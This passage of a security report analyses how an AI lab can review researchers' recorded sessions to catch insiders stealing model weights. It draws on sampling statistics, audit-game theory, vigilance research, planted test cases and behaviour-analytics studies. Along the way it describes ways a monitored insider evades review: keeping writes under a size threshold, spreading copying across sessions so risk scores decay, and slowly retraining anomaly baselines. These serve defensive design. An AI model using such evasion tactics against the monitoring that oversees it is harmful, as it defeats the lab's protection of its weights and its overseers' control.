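Concentration also makes estimates less precise, because sessions from the same person resemble one another. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives the usual correction, the design effect D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number sampled from each group and ρ measures how alike the members of a group are, from 0 to 1. In its example, a survey of cattle for brucellosis needs 545 animals if infections are independent, but 1,477 if vets test 20 per herd and ρ is 0.09. If sessions from one researcher were as alike as cattle in one of these herds, a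 sample of 1,000 sessions, 20 from each researcher, would give about the same precision as 370 independent sessions.

Quotas can also make reviews predictable. If the lab reviews exactly five sessions per person per year, a researcher who knows that reviewers have examined five of theirs by August also knows they won't examine another until January. The lab should select some sessions from the whole pool, regardless of how many it has already reviewed for each person.

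### Weighting the sample by risk

A lab can also review more of the sessions that look risky. Suppose software scores each session by comparing it with normal behaviour, and puts 2,500 of the 50,000 in a high-risk group. The lab can still review only 1,000 sessions. It could ignore the scores, review only high-risk sessions, or review 800 high-risk sessions (32% of them) and 200 of the other 47,500 (0.4%). The table shows each option's chance of catching at least one of five harmful sessions, depending on how good the scores are and assuming reviewers recognise every harmful session they review.

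| Reviews | Three of the five are in the high-risk group | Scores are no better than chance | All five are in the low-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from the whole pool | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 800 high-risk, 200 low-risk | 69% | 9.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 high-risk, none low-risk | 78% | 9.6% | 0% |

Even a moderately good score raises the chance of catching a harmful session from about one in ten to more than two in three. With 70% sensitivity, the mixed plan still has a 54% chance. A useless score does no harm on average, because each harmful session still has a 2% chance of review. But if an insider knows how to avoid a high score and makes all the harmful sessions look ordinary, a lab that reviews only high-risk sessions is certain to miss them.

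Including the 200 low-risk picks lowers the catch rate by about nine percentage points when the scores are good, but it is worthwhile because they are the lab's only direct evidence about what the scores miss. That evidence is weak for rare harms. Even if all 200 picks are clean, the low-risk group could still contain about 700 harmful sessions, by the rule of three. The picks are much better at finding a more common fault that nobody thought to include in the score. If 2% of low-risk sessions had such a fault, 200 picks would have a 98% chance of including at least one case.

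Estimating an overall rate from a weighted sample requires undoing the weighting. Suppose reviewers find a minor fault in 40 of the 800 high-risk sessions and two of the 200 low-risk ones. The raw rate is 42 in 1,000, or 4.2%. But each high-risk review represents about three sessions and each low-risk review about 238, so the estimate for the whole lab is about 600 faulty sessions, or 1.2%. Most of that estimate comes from the two low-risk sessions, and finding one more faulty low-risk session would have raised it by about 238.

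The social scientists in Vital City describe this division of labour for New York's police. Using 2,858 encounters that the monitor's team had already audited, they trained models to tell from the words on a recording whether an officer had detained someone or merely talked to them. The models were right about 80% of the time. The researchers estimate that reviewing just the top 1% of videos by score would uncover thousands of undocumented stops a month, but they would keep random audits to establish baseline rates. New York had plenty of examples to train on because undocumented stops are so common. A lab with five harmful sessions a year, none of them yet discovered, has no such examples. The veterinary formulas for risk-based sampling also require the relative risk of each group, which nobody has measured for theft of weights.

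### The Los Angeles gang unit

Random selection loses much of its value if people can predict which recordings are eligible. *Countless hours of LAPD body camera videos go unwatched* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) reports that Los Angeles police chief Michel Moore said gang officers in the city's Mission Division were suspected of "gaming" the rules on body cameras. The rules required random checks on stops of gang suspects, but only where officers took no enforcement action. *LAPD considering stronger body camera policy in light of recent scandals* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) adds that auditors selected eight such stops roughly every four weeks. Moore said the officers had searched cars without justification, thinking that nobody would review the footage.

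The random checks excluded stops in which officers found a gun and made an arrest. They covered stops that turned up nothing, but auditors could select one only if officers had recorded or reported it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Brass knuckles, body cams and bad behavior* (2024), an investigator later noticed that the officers tended to switch on their cameras when they found guns or drugs, and sometimes never switched them on when they found nothing.

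The random checks didn't uncover any of this. The case began with a complaint about a traffic stop in December 2022. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD seeks to fire 2 officers in gang unit* (2023) reported that investigators then reviewed the unit's other stops and found many more with missing video or paperwork. By 2026, most of the unit's officers and supervisors had resigned or lost their jobs, according to the Miami Herald's *An LAPD gang?* (2026). The internal investigation had found an "overwhelming pattern of intentional policy violations".

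The eligibility rule was only part of the problem. Los Angeles officers record about 8,000 encounters a day, and the department carried out about 8,800 random camera audits a year plus 1,500 spot checks on gang stops. The random audits checked only whether the officer had switched the camera on promptly and whether the recording included the two minutes before that, so an officer could pass even if the recording clearly showed an illegal search. An internal report also found that the monthly audits didn't count lapses for which officers had given an accepted excuse, which kept compliance rates near perfect.

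After the scandal broke, Moore said audits across the department had found no such misconduct in any other division. In May 2026 the department temporarily disbanded another gang unit, at 77th Street, whose officers are accused of disabling their cameras to make unrecorded "ghost stops". The new allegations may concern later conduct, so they don't prove the 2023 audits missed anything. But the internal report had already listed 77th Street among the places with camera lapses. The inspector general's later random sample included 541 detained people, only four of them from Mission, so it could add little about that division.

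A lab could write a rule with the same flaw. If it reviews only sessions that write more than a gigabyte to disk, a thief can stay under the limit by writing 900 megabytes at a time. Every session should have some chance of review, including those that led to widely admired successes. The lab should also compare its recordings with a separate log of who loaded the weights to find sessions with no recording, much as the inspector general's staff compared videos with stop reports.

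### Audit games

Researchers in game theory have studied how an auditor should choose when the person under audit knows the rules and reacts to them. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, take a hospital whose employees might snoop on patients' records. The hospital can inspect only one of n possible targets, so it assigns each target a probability of inspection. It also sets a punishment x between 0 and 1. Harsh punishment costs the hospital something even if nobody offends, for example by making staff fearful. The hospital commits to this policy first. The employee learns it and then attacks whichever target pays best. If the hospital inspects a target with probability p, the employee expects to gain:

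p × (payoff if inspected − x) + (1 − p) × (payoff if not inspected)

To find the best policy, the hospital solves a separate problem for each of the n targets, assuming that target is the employee's best choice. It then keeps the best of the n solutions. Each problem is hard to solve because it multiplies two unknowns, the probability and the punishment. Blocki and colleagues found a method that gets as close as desired to the best answer in a reasonable time.

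A small example with made-up payoffs shows why the policy has to be random. An insider could steal weights, worth 10 to them, or a dataset, worth 4, and loses 10 if caught. The reviewer has time to check for only one kind of theft. If the reviewer always checks for stolen weights, the insider takes the dataset and gains 4. If the reviewer chooses at random, checking for stolen weights 59% of the time and stolen data 41% of the time, the insider expects to lose about 1.8 whichever they steal, and does better to steal nothing.

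The policy works even though the insider knows the review rates. Blocki and colleagues compare it to a good encryption method, which should be secure even when everyone knows how it works. A lab could therefore announce its review rates, as long as it draws the sessions after they have ended and no researcher can influence the draw.

Random selection doesn't make up for very low coverage, however. At 2% coverage, an insider who needs only one session to steal something has a 98% chance of not being caught, even if reviewers recognize every theft they watch. The expected loss then exceeds the expected gain only if being caught is more than 49 times as bad for the insider as success is good. If reviewers recognize 70% of the thefts they watch, the ratio rises to about 70. Losing a job and going to prison may outweigh the pleasure of reading a celebrity's medical file by that much, but perhaps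 not the money a foreign government would pay for a frontier model's weights.

Later work made the model more realistic. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) allows several auditors, each of whom can inspect only certain targets, such as managers who audit only their own staff. A lab in which reviewers can enter only some research compartments has the same restriction. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) considers many different agents who respond to one auditor's policy. It compares audit probabilities to road tolls, which change drivers' behaviour by changing what each route costs.

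*Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested a related model on real hospital logs. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the monitoring software produced more than 30,000 alerts each working day, far more than the privacy staff could check. The researchers took 28 working days of logs from 2017 and sorted suspicious accesses into seven types, based on whether the employee and patient shared a surname, a department or an address, or lived close together. These types produced about 420 alerts a day. The model then chose a random order for investigating the types and a cap on the effort spent on each.

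Yan and colleagues simulated the offenders. They drew 50 employees and 50 patients from the logs and let each simulated employee, after seeing the audit policy, choose one patient's record to snoop on or none. Their method beat three simpler policies. One investigated the types in a random order, another set the caps at random, and the third always started with the most damaging type. The third, which is probably what a sensible manager would do first, did very badly because the simulated employees could see which types the auditor would never reach. With a budget of at least 90 investigations a day, the new method deterred every simulated employee. A test on 1,000 credit applications gave similar results.

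That budget covers more than a fifth of the alerts in the test, so the result is weak evidence about a lab that reviews 2% of its sessions. The test also didn't measure whether the policy would catch or deter a real snooper. It used invented payoffs, in which an employee gained between 10 and 27 points for a successful snoop and lost 15 for being caught. Yan and colleagues call these numbers ad hoc and say it is unclear how much the results depend on them. They also assumed that the hospital loses exactly what the employee gains. That is plainly wrong at an AI lab, where a thief might sell weights for a few million dollars while the lab or the public loses far more.

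The objection that people are not perfectly rational is at least as serious. In the model, employees know the audit policy, calculate their odds correctly and attack only when they expect to gain. Real insiders may be angry, frightened, under threat from someone else or convinced they are doing right, and a small change in the odds may not affect them. Others may badly overestimate the chance of being caught, which helps the lab for as long as they believe it. The model also treats each attack as a single event. Yan and colleagues point out that real attacks may take several steps, so an auditor could catch the attacker before the last one. This makes the model too pessimistic for a lab whose weights take days to copy.

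## How well do people spot rare misconduct when they watch?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of what share of misconduct reviewers catch in privileged sessions, so the 70% figure remains an assumption. The nearest evidence comes from decades of psychological research on radar watchers, baggage screeners and camera operators. People detect less as a watch goes on, and they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

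### Watching for a long time

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial for two hours and reported its rare double steps. They caught fewer of these as the watch went on. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that the decline was robust after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so managers may not improve poor reviewing by telling reviewers to pay more attention.

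Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it occurs in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. Its size varies with the task. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a monotonous task on which detection fell by 15% in 30 minutes.

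Detection can fall because the watcher gets worse at telling targets from harmless events, or because the watcher wants more evidence before reporting anything. Signal detection theory separates the two. It measures the ability to tell them apart as:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of targets that the watcher reports, F is the share of harmless events that the watcher wrongly reports, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who reports 84% of targets and 16% of harmless events has a d′ of about 2. If that person becomes more cautious and reports only 50% of targets and 2.3% of harmless events, d′ is still about 2. They can see the difference as well as before but now miss half the targets. (Psychologists call d′ "sensitivity", but what a lab needs to know, the reviewer sensitivity of the earlier calculations, is H.)

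Researchers have argued since the 1960s about which of these causes the decrement. Klein and Feltmate describe a long run of early experiments that mostly found growing caution. In 1995, a meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that d′ fell in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions. The average drop was fairly large, at 0.71 times the typical random variation in the scores. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes more recent research that attributes much of the decline to caution. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that common tasks produce too few false alarms to measure d′ reliably. Watchers may also stop looking for a while, which lowers both H and F and is hard to distinguish from the other explanations. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the cause as an open problem.

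A lab can easily counter reviewers' caution by telling them to refer any session they have doubts about for further review. That rule won't help a reviewer whose attention has wandered, but short breaks might. In one early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

### Missing what is rare

Even a fresh observer with unlimited time misses rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search simulated images of luggage for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. At 10%, the miss rate was 16%. These are shares of the targets present, so the increase isn't just a result of having fewer to find.

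This low-prevalence effect differs from the vigilance decrement in a way that matters for recorded sessions. In vigilance experiments, the target appears only briefly. In baggage and cancer screening, people miss rare targets even though, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains, the image stays until the searcher decides to move on.

Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues later found it in US Transportation Security Administration officers, and Evans and colleagues found it in radiologists, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

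Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One explanation is haste. After hundreds of empty images, searchers get into the habit of answering "nothing there" before they finish looking. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts this explanation for some circumstances. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues forced people to respond more slowly in later experiments, detection of rare targets did not improve. This suggests that haste is not the whole explanation.

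Eye-tracking studies suggest that searchers miss some rare targets because they never look at them. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers looked directly at fewer objects in each image as targets became rarer. They also answered "absent" faster and became less willing to report a target, so other misses probably happen because the searcher looks at the object and decides against it. A lab that only sets a minimum time per session would be assuming that reviewers miss misconduct because they rush.

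Targets in session review may be far rarer than in any of these experiments. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) put the rates in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers at the example lab who examine 1,000 random sessions a year would encounter one about once a decade. The miss rate in the luggage experiment rose by 14 percentage points when targets went from 10% to 1%. If it kept rising by that much for every further tenfold drop, it would reach 58% at the example lab's base rate. This estimate extrapolates very far from two data points, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. Still, it is a reason to treat 70% sensitivity as optimistic for an unaided reviewer.

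### Experiments closer to security work

Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested the low-prevalence effect on malicious email. Participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages (three, 15 or 60 per person). The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell faster and faster as attacks became rarer. This implies that as software removes more attacks, people become worse at catching the ones that remain, which Sawyer and Hancock call a "prevalence paradox". The security company Kaspersky draws the same lesson for email filters.

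This experiment is closer to session review than luggage screening is, because the participants read text and judged whether it was what it appeared to be. But they had clerical work to do at the same time, whereas a session reviewer has no other task. Each person saw only three attacks at the lowest rate, so the experiment shows the overall trend better than it shows any individual's ability.

Watching is the main task of camera operators. In a 1973 experiment by Tickner and Poulton, observers detected about 84% of staged events when they watched nine television pictures at once, but only 64% with sixteen, according to Russell's *The Human Ceiling*, a white paper from the video-security company Ambient.ai. For *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*, Donald and Donald (2014) had 42 operators and 31 novices watch 90 minutes of footage from a heavy-industry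 site. Participants varied a good deal in how they managed their attention, so a single curve of decline would describe many of them badly.

Watchers have to recognise what an event means as well as see it. *Predicting when a crime is about to take place on CCTV* (Jarrett, 2010) describes a test in which 12 experienced operators watched 24 real clips of 15 seconds each, half of which ended just before a crime. The operators picked the right ones 55.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and did no better than people with no experience. Harmful intent was hard to see even with short clips, full attention and a crime rate of one in two, so neither boredom nor rarity can explain the result.

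### Do operators miss 95% of activity after 22 minutes?

People shopping for video-monitoring software often read that an operator misses 45% of activity after 12 minutes and 95% after 22. Russell looked into these numbers and rejected them as having "no traceable source".

A 1999 guide to school security is the closest thing to an official origin for the claim that people lose attention after 20 minutes of watching monitors. Mary Green of Sandia National Laboratories wrote it for the US National Institute of Justice. It describes experiments at Sandia about 20 years earlier, in which people watched monitors for several hours a day, looking for particular events. After only 20 minutes, most people's attention had fallen to "well below acceptable levels". The guide gives no miss rate and doesn't explain how the experimenters measured attention or what level they considered acceptable. US congressional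 auditors repeated the statement almost word for word in 2002, also without a percentage.

The claim changed as vendors and trade magazines passed it along. An IBM brochure attributes the 20-minute limit to "tests". Engebretson (2006), in *Video Analytics*, also cites unnamed tests but says viewers of a fairly static picture stop recognising changes at all after 15 minutes. Avigilon (2023), which sells video analytics, presents Green's guide as a study of operator performance. Security Buyer's *Two-speed brains explain CCTV blindness* says operators miss more than 90% of information after 20 minutes and credits research quoted "extensively on the web". Ambient.ai published Russell's rejection of the 95% figure, but it tells customers in *AI Strategies to Reduce MTTA in Physical Security Operations* that operators may overlook up to 90% after 20 minutes.

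Industry participants in the IPVM discussion *How Many Camera Views Can Be Effectively Monitored?* asked repeatedly for the study behind the 20-minute figure, but nobody produced it. One participant offered a different number, a 50% loss of attention every 20 minutes, and promised references from France.

No published experiment seems to support the 95% figure, which is far larger than the 15% decline over half an hour on a monotonous task. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* may add to the confusion because it gives a miss rate as high as 95% for airport baggage screeners, but that rate is unrelated to time on watch. The worry about long watches is sound, but the 22-minute statistic is not a good basis for a lab's staffing plan.

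### How much of this applies to session review?

A session reviewer has several advantages over someone watching a live camera, starting with a record that doesn't disappear. Klein and Feltmate report that the psychologist Donald Broadbent, after reviewing the early research, expected no decline in detection for signals that stay in view. A line of code in a transcript stays in view as long as the reviewer wants. A reviewer who needs about 23 minutes for a transcript could also take a break after each one, about when detection typically starts to decline. Watching three hours of video in one sitting is much more like Mackworth's clock test.

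The effect of fast playback is harder to assess. In the 1995 meta-analysis, a faster stream of events made the decline much worse on some tasks, including those where people had to compare a sight or sound with a remembered standard. A reviewer does roughly the same thing when watching a screen recording for anything abnormal. A faster stream did not have this effect when people compared symbols such as letters and digits, but only eight of the 138 conditions were of that type, and none of this research used code.

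Search helps more than playback speed does. Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues, in *See no evil*, distinguish operators who have a well-defined goal, to find a described person or vehicle, from those who watch for anything suspicious. The second group may be told only to "look out for incidents", and they fall back on habit, hunches and prejudice. Searching a transcript for every write to disk turns part of an open-ended watch into a defined search. The computer finds every match, however rare, and the reviewer only has to judge the results.

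Session reviewers may find it harder than luggage screeners to judge what they see. A screener who recognises a gun knows it is prohibited, but a command that copies weights to a shared folder may be identical to one that a colleague ran honestly last week. Sabotage may be a single changed line in an evaluation script that looks like an ordinary bug. *What makes phishing emails hard for humans to detect?* argues from earlier research that how closely a malicious email resembles a person's normal email is a key predictor of whether they will detect it. A thief who has planned the theft to look like ordinary work benefits from the same effect.

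Rarity probably makes the judgement worse too. A reviewer who has asked about 200 odd-looking files and received 200 innocent explanations will tend to assume an innocent explanation for the 201st without asking. This is a guess about how the low-prevalence effect would carry over, but Sawyer and Hancock's result makes it reasonable. This tendency differs from alert fatigue, since it could develop in a reviewer who has never seen a software alert.

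### Planting test cases

The most direct remedy is to show reviewers harmful sessions more often. Airports use a similar approach called threat image projection, which Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger describe as software that projects pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons and bombs onto some of the bags being scanned. Many countries require it. Screeners see one message when they miss a fake threat and another when they correctly detect one. Airports also use the system to measure how well screeners detect threats, as Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues explain.

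The evidence that planting test cases improves detection is mixed. In their later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including having two people search together. The only one that raised detection of rare targets was inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into long stretches where targets were rare and searchers got no feedback. It also raised false alarms, which suggests that people became more willing to report a target rather than better at spotting one. This could still be a good trade for a lab, because a false alarm at the review stage may only mean asking a researcher a question, while a miss may lead to the loss of the model weights.

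One failed remedy was adding common targets to improve detection of different, rare ones. A lab that plants only crude thefts may therefore train its reviewers to find those without making them better at spotting other misconduct.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Study Suggests Repetition of Rare Events Could Reduce Screening Mistakes* (2013) concludes from simulated camera surveillance that guards could improve by seeing rare events repeatedly. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* credits the airport method with improving vigilance and motivation, but the company is not a neutral source because it has supported the UK's programme for over 20 years. By contrast, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

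Double review is a poor use of scarce reviewers when most sessions go unread. If each reviewer independently recognises 70% of harmful sessions, two together will recognise 91%. But with time for 1,000 reviews, the example lab could double-review only 500 sessions, so its chance of catching a given harmful session would fall from 1.4% to 0.91%. A second review is worthwhile only when the session is more than about three times as likely to be harmful as the next unread session, which might be true of the most suspicious ones.

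Planting test sessions reduces coverage much less. If the lab puts 50 among its 1,000 yearly reviews, coverage of real sessions drops from 2% to 1.9%, so the lab can expect to catch more harmful sessions if reviewer sensitivity rises from 70% to at least 74%. Reviewers would see a harmful session about once in every 20 reviews instead of once a decade. The tests would also give the lab its first measurement of sensitivity. If reviewers caught 35 of the 50, the estimate would be 70%, give or take about 13 percentage points. With five reviewers, though, each would get only ten tests a year, and a margin of nearly 30 points is far too wide to judge anyone's performance after one year.

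A convincing test session is harder to make than an X-ray image of a gun. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected threats look artificial, which may undermine the method. A lab's test sessions would have the same flaw if the typing rhythm were too regular, or if a theft appeared in the notebook log but not in the network log. Reviewers would soon learn to spot the fakes, and the lab would record a high detection rate that didn't measure how well they catch real thieves.

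The safest way to avoid such flaws is to have a volunteer researcher carry out the theft or sabotage during otherwise normal work, using dummy weights of the right size and giving a believable purpose for the session. If a reviewer asks what the variable called "out" contains, the volunteer has to answer as a thief would, because the lab also needs to test whether reviewers catch plausible lies. The planted sessions should cover several methods, some of them subtle, and the lab should regularly replace old sessions with new ones. It should also guard the collection closely, since realistic examples of how to steal its weights would be very useful to someone planning a theft.

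An internal auditor could hold the list of planted sessions and, when a reviewer reports one, step in before anyone suspends the volunteer's access or calls the police. But if nearly every harmful session that reviewers find is a test, they may start to assume that the next one is too, and respond slowly to a real theft. Reviewers should have to treat every case as real until the auditor tells them otherwise, and the lab should measure how quickly they act as well as whether they notice.

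Reviewers also need to hear about the test sessions they missed, ideally the same day. For reviewing recorded CCTV, Hillstrom, Hope and Nee (2008) recommend practice in which people can miss targets and get feedback when they do. A lab could combine this with the bursts that worked for Wolfe and colleagues by starting each reviewer's shift with a few short transcripts, half of them harmful, and giving the answers immediately. Reviewers would know it was practice, so it wouldn't measure their performance on the real queue. Only unannounced test sessions can do that, and only for the kinds of misconduct that someone at the lab has thought of.

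## How does behaviour analytics choose the sessions to review?

Practice can help reviewers recognise misconduct, but only in the sessions they open. When they review just 2% of sessions, choosing which ones to open matters more than practice. In the earlier comparison of sampling plans, using a moderately good risk score raised the chance of catching at least one of five harmful sessions from about 10% to 69%. Such scores usually come from behaviour analytics, which vendors sell as user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA). An entity is anything other than a person that acts on a network, such as a laptop or a service account.

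*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) distinguishes signature detection, which looks for patterns someone has already decided are bad, from anomaly detection, which treats anything unusual for a particular user or machine as suspect. Behaviour analytics is mostly anomaly detection. It may catch people who abuse legitimate privileges in ways that are hard to write into a rule, as a researcher with permission to load the weights could. But a patient insider can gradually train the system to treat improper behaviour as normal.

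### Scoring a session

The software first reduces each session to a few features, such as the start time, the machine, the number of files read, the bytes moved and the commands. The rest of the analysis is limited to these features. For example, if the log leaves out the destination of a copy, no later calculation can recover it.

The software then builds a baseline, a summary of normal behaviour, for each person and for a peer group such as the rest of the team. The personal baseline shows when someone's habits change. The peer baseline lets the software assess a new employee, and it shows when behaviour that is new for one person is routine for their colleagues. The software can measure how many standard deviations a quantity is from its average. A machine or a command has no average, so the software checks whether the person has used it before.

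Suppose a researcher at the example lab opens a notebook at 22:00 on a machine they have never used, and writes 38 GB to disk. In this example, the software scores a quantity by averaging its departures from the two baselines and dividing by five, and it ignores scores below 0.3. The first use of a machine scores 0.6. All the values are invented, and the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

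| Feature | This session | Researcher's usual | Peers' usual | Score | Flags a day, whole lab | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data written | 38 GB | 6 ± 8 GB | 14 ± 12 GB | 0.6 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Start time | 22:00 | 13:00 ± 3 h | 14:00 ± 4 h | 0.5 | 15 | 0.20 |
| Machine | First use | – | – | 0.6 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Files read | 12 | 10 ± 4 | 11 ± 5 | 0.07 | – | 0 |
| Commands | All familiar | – | – | 0 | – | 0 |

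The 38 GB is four standard deviations above the researcher's own average and two above the peers', which gives a score of 0.6. The new machine also scores 0.6 but counts for half as much, because flags for new machines are four times as common at this lab. The weight is:

weight = score / (1 + flags a day / 10)

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, used this formula in a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. To combine the weights, Canale treats each one as a separate chance that something is wrong, and calculates the chance that at least one of them is right:

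risk = 1 − (1 − 0.40)(1 − 0.20)(1 − 0.20) = 0.62

Canale's threshold for an alert is 0.7, so this session would go unflagged.

A careful thief may spread the copying over several evenings, so the software also carries over risk from earlier sessions. Suppose the researcher's session 24 hours before had left a risk of 0.5. Canale halves old risk every six hours, so only 0.03 would remain and the combined risk would be 0.63. If the risk halved every 24 hours instead, 0.25 would remain and the combined risk would reach 0.71, enough to flag the session. But a longer half-life also lets risk from harmless oddities build up. In Canale's simulation, lengthening the half-life from one hour to 24 raised false alarms from about 10 a day to 120.

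Adding up risk per person also requires a reliable table of who owns which accounts and machines. When Canale removed the list of devices, each employee and their laptop were scored separately, with half the evidence each, and false alarms rose by 64%.

Finally, the lab can review every session above a threshold or only the highest-scoring sessions each day. A threshold creates little work on quiet days, but the workload is hard to predict. Canale set thresholds to produce no more than ten false alarms a day in three simulated periods, then tested them on seven others. Each of the better methods exceeded that limit in two to four of the seven. A daily ranking suits a small team better because reviewers can match the number of sessions to the time available, although they will have sessions to review even in a month when nothing suspicious happens.

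The discount for common flags greatly improved detection. At ten false alarms a day, departures from baseline alone found only 7% of the simulated attacks. Adding fixed rules raised this to 10%, and applying the discount as well raised it to 49%.

### Why nearly every flag is harmless

The scarcity of harmful sessions puts a limit on how often any such system can be right. If b is the base rate, r the recall and q the false-positive rate, a share b·r of all sessions are harmful and flagged, while a share (1 − b)·q are harmless and flagged. The precision is therefore:

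precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·q)

This is Bayes' theorem, which Axelsson applied to intrusion detection. Suppose the example lab buys software with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, which would be very good. In a year, the software flags an average of 4.5 of the five harmful sessions and about 500 of the 49,995 harmless ones, for a total of about 504, or two per working day. A reviewer could read both transcripts in about 46 minutes, using the earlier guess of 23 minutes each, so the volume is manageable. But only about one flagged session in 112 is harmful, a precision of 0.9%.

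For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be near 0.009%, which is one harmless session in about 11,000, or four or five a year. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would lift precision only from 0.9% to 1%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would nearly double precision.

Axelsson imagined a small site that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would then care when the alarm went off.

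Real security teams can have even worse odds. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large operations centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. Those alerts came from many kinds of security tool, so the figure is weak evidence of the precision a lab would get from software that scores only research sessions.

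A precision of 0.9% is still useful, because a flagged session at the example lab is 89 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. Reviewers with 70% sensitivity who read all 504 flagged sessions would recognise about three of the five harmful sessions, while 1,000 random reviews a year would find one about every 14 years. The lab has to treat the flags as a way to choose what to read, and managers who see a colleague's name on the list should know that a flag by itself is very weak evidence against a researcher.

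### Tests on invented employees

The example lab's 90% and 1% are assumptions, and most of the research that might support them uses data from invented employees. Carnegie Mellon University created the CERT dataset, named after its Computer Emergency Response Team. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) describes the dataset as one of the most widely used in the field. Its logs cover logins, files, emails, web visits and portable devices at a virtual company. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), release 4.2 contains nearly 33 million activities by 1,000 employees, and experts inserted about 7,300 abnormal ones by hand for 70 of them.

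So 7% of the staff are malicious, a high rate for any employer. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports a test on 76,622 user-days from this release, of which 966 (1.3%) were malicious. A user-day is one person's activity on one day. (The paper wrongly calls CERT a real enterprise dataset.) Its method combined evidence from several kinds of log and cut false alarms from about 80 a day to about six. The most precise version used only email, and 22.5% of its flags were right. If that version kept the same recall and false-positive rate at the example lab, where the base rate is one in 10,000, about one flag in 440 would be right.

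In the same test, a rival method raised only 0.42 false alarms a day but detected almost nobody, so a low number of false alarms isn't enough on its own.

Canale ran the methods from the simulated company on release 4.2 without adapting them. Flagging raw departures from baseline detected 89% of the insider cases but raised 291 false alarms a day. If each false alarm concerned a different employee, 29% of staff would come under suspicion every day. Combining the signals cut the false alarms to between 1.5 and 5.4 a day but also cut recall to about 47%. At the same rates, the example lab would flag two or three of its five harmful sessions a year, along with between 75 and 270 harmless ones. A system designed for one company might do better, but these results make 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate look optimistic.

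Some studies also train their software on labelled examples of misconduct that a lab couldn't supply. *MambaITD* (2025) describes a detector trained on such examples, with artificial ones added because real ones are scarce. One training set in *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) has 84 malicious sequences and 146,721 normal ones. A lab that has never caught a thief would have even fewer malicious examples. The transformer study is closer to a lab's position because its model learns only from normal behaviour.

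Invented staff may also be too predictable. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) lists several gaps in CERT. For example, the dataset has no data theft carried out in stages and no modern workplace records such as chat threads and code reviews. The paper presents a replacement dataset, so its criticism may be biased, but a careful theft of weights could well happen in stages. But real logs rarely include known misconduct. *Chimera* (2025) describes one collection of real Windows activity that has no labelled threats.

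An exception is a 58-day record of logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which includes the activity of a red team authorised to attack the network as a test. Canale's baselines raised 32,000 flags a day for novelty on this data, because millions of legitimate logins also paired a user with a machine for the first time. Even with 100 false alarms a day, Canale's methods produced only one correct alert, with evidence on 19 of the 169 red-team cases. The test was hard because the data included only one kind of log and no table linking accounts to people. Still, real staff did new things far too often for the method to work well.

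New kinds of misconduct are also harder to detect. In the simulated company, Canale tuned a set of rules when 16 types of attack existed, then wrote ten more types. The rules found 85% of the familiar attacks and 22% of the new ones. A more complex method, which also spread risk between linked accounts and machines, found 97% of the familiar attacks and 30% of the new ones.

Ndichu and colleagues rank tests on public benchmarks such as CERT below trials with working analysts, and found only a few such trials among the 87 studies at the core of their survey. A lab should therefore expect a vendor's detection rate to fall after installation. It can measure the drop by running its planted test sessions through the software before any reviewer sees them.

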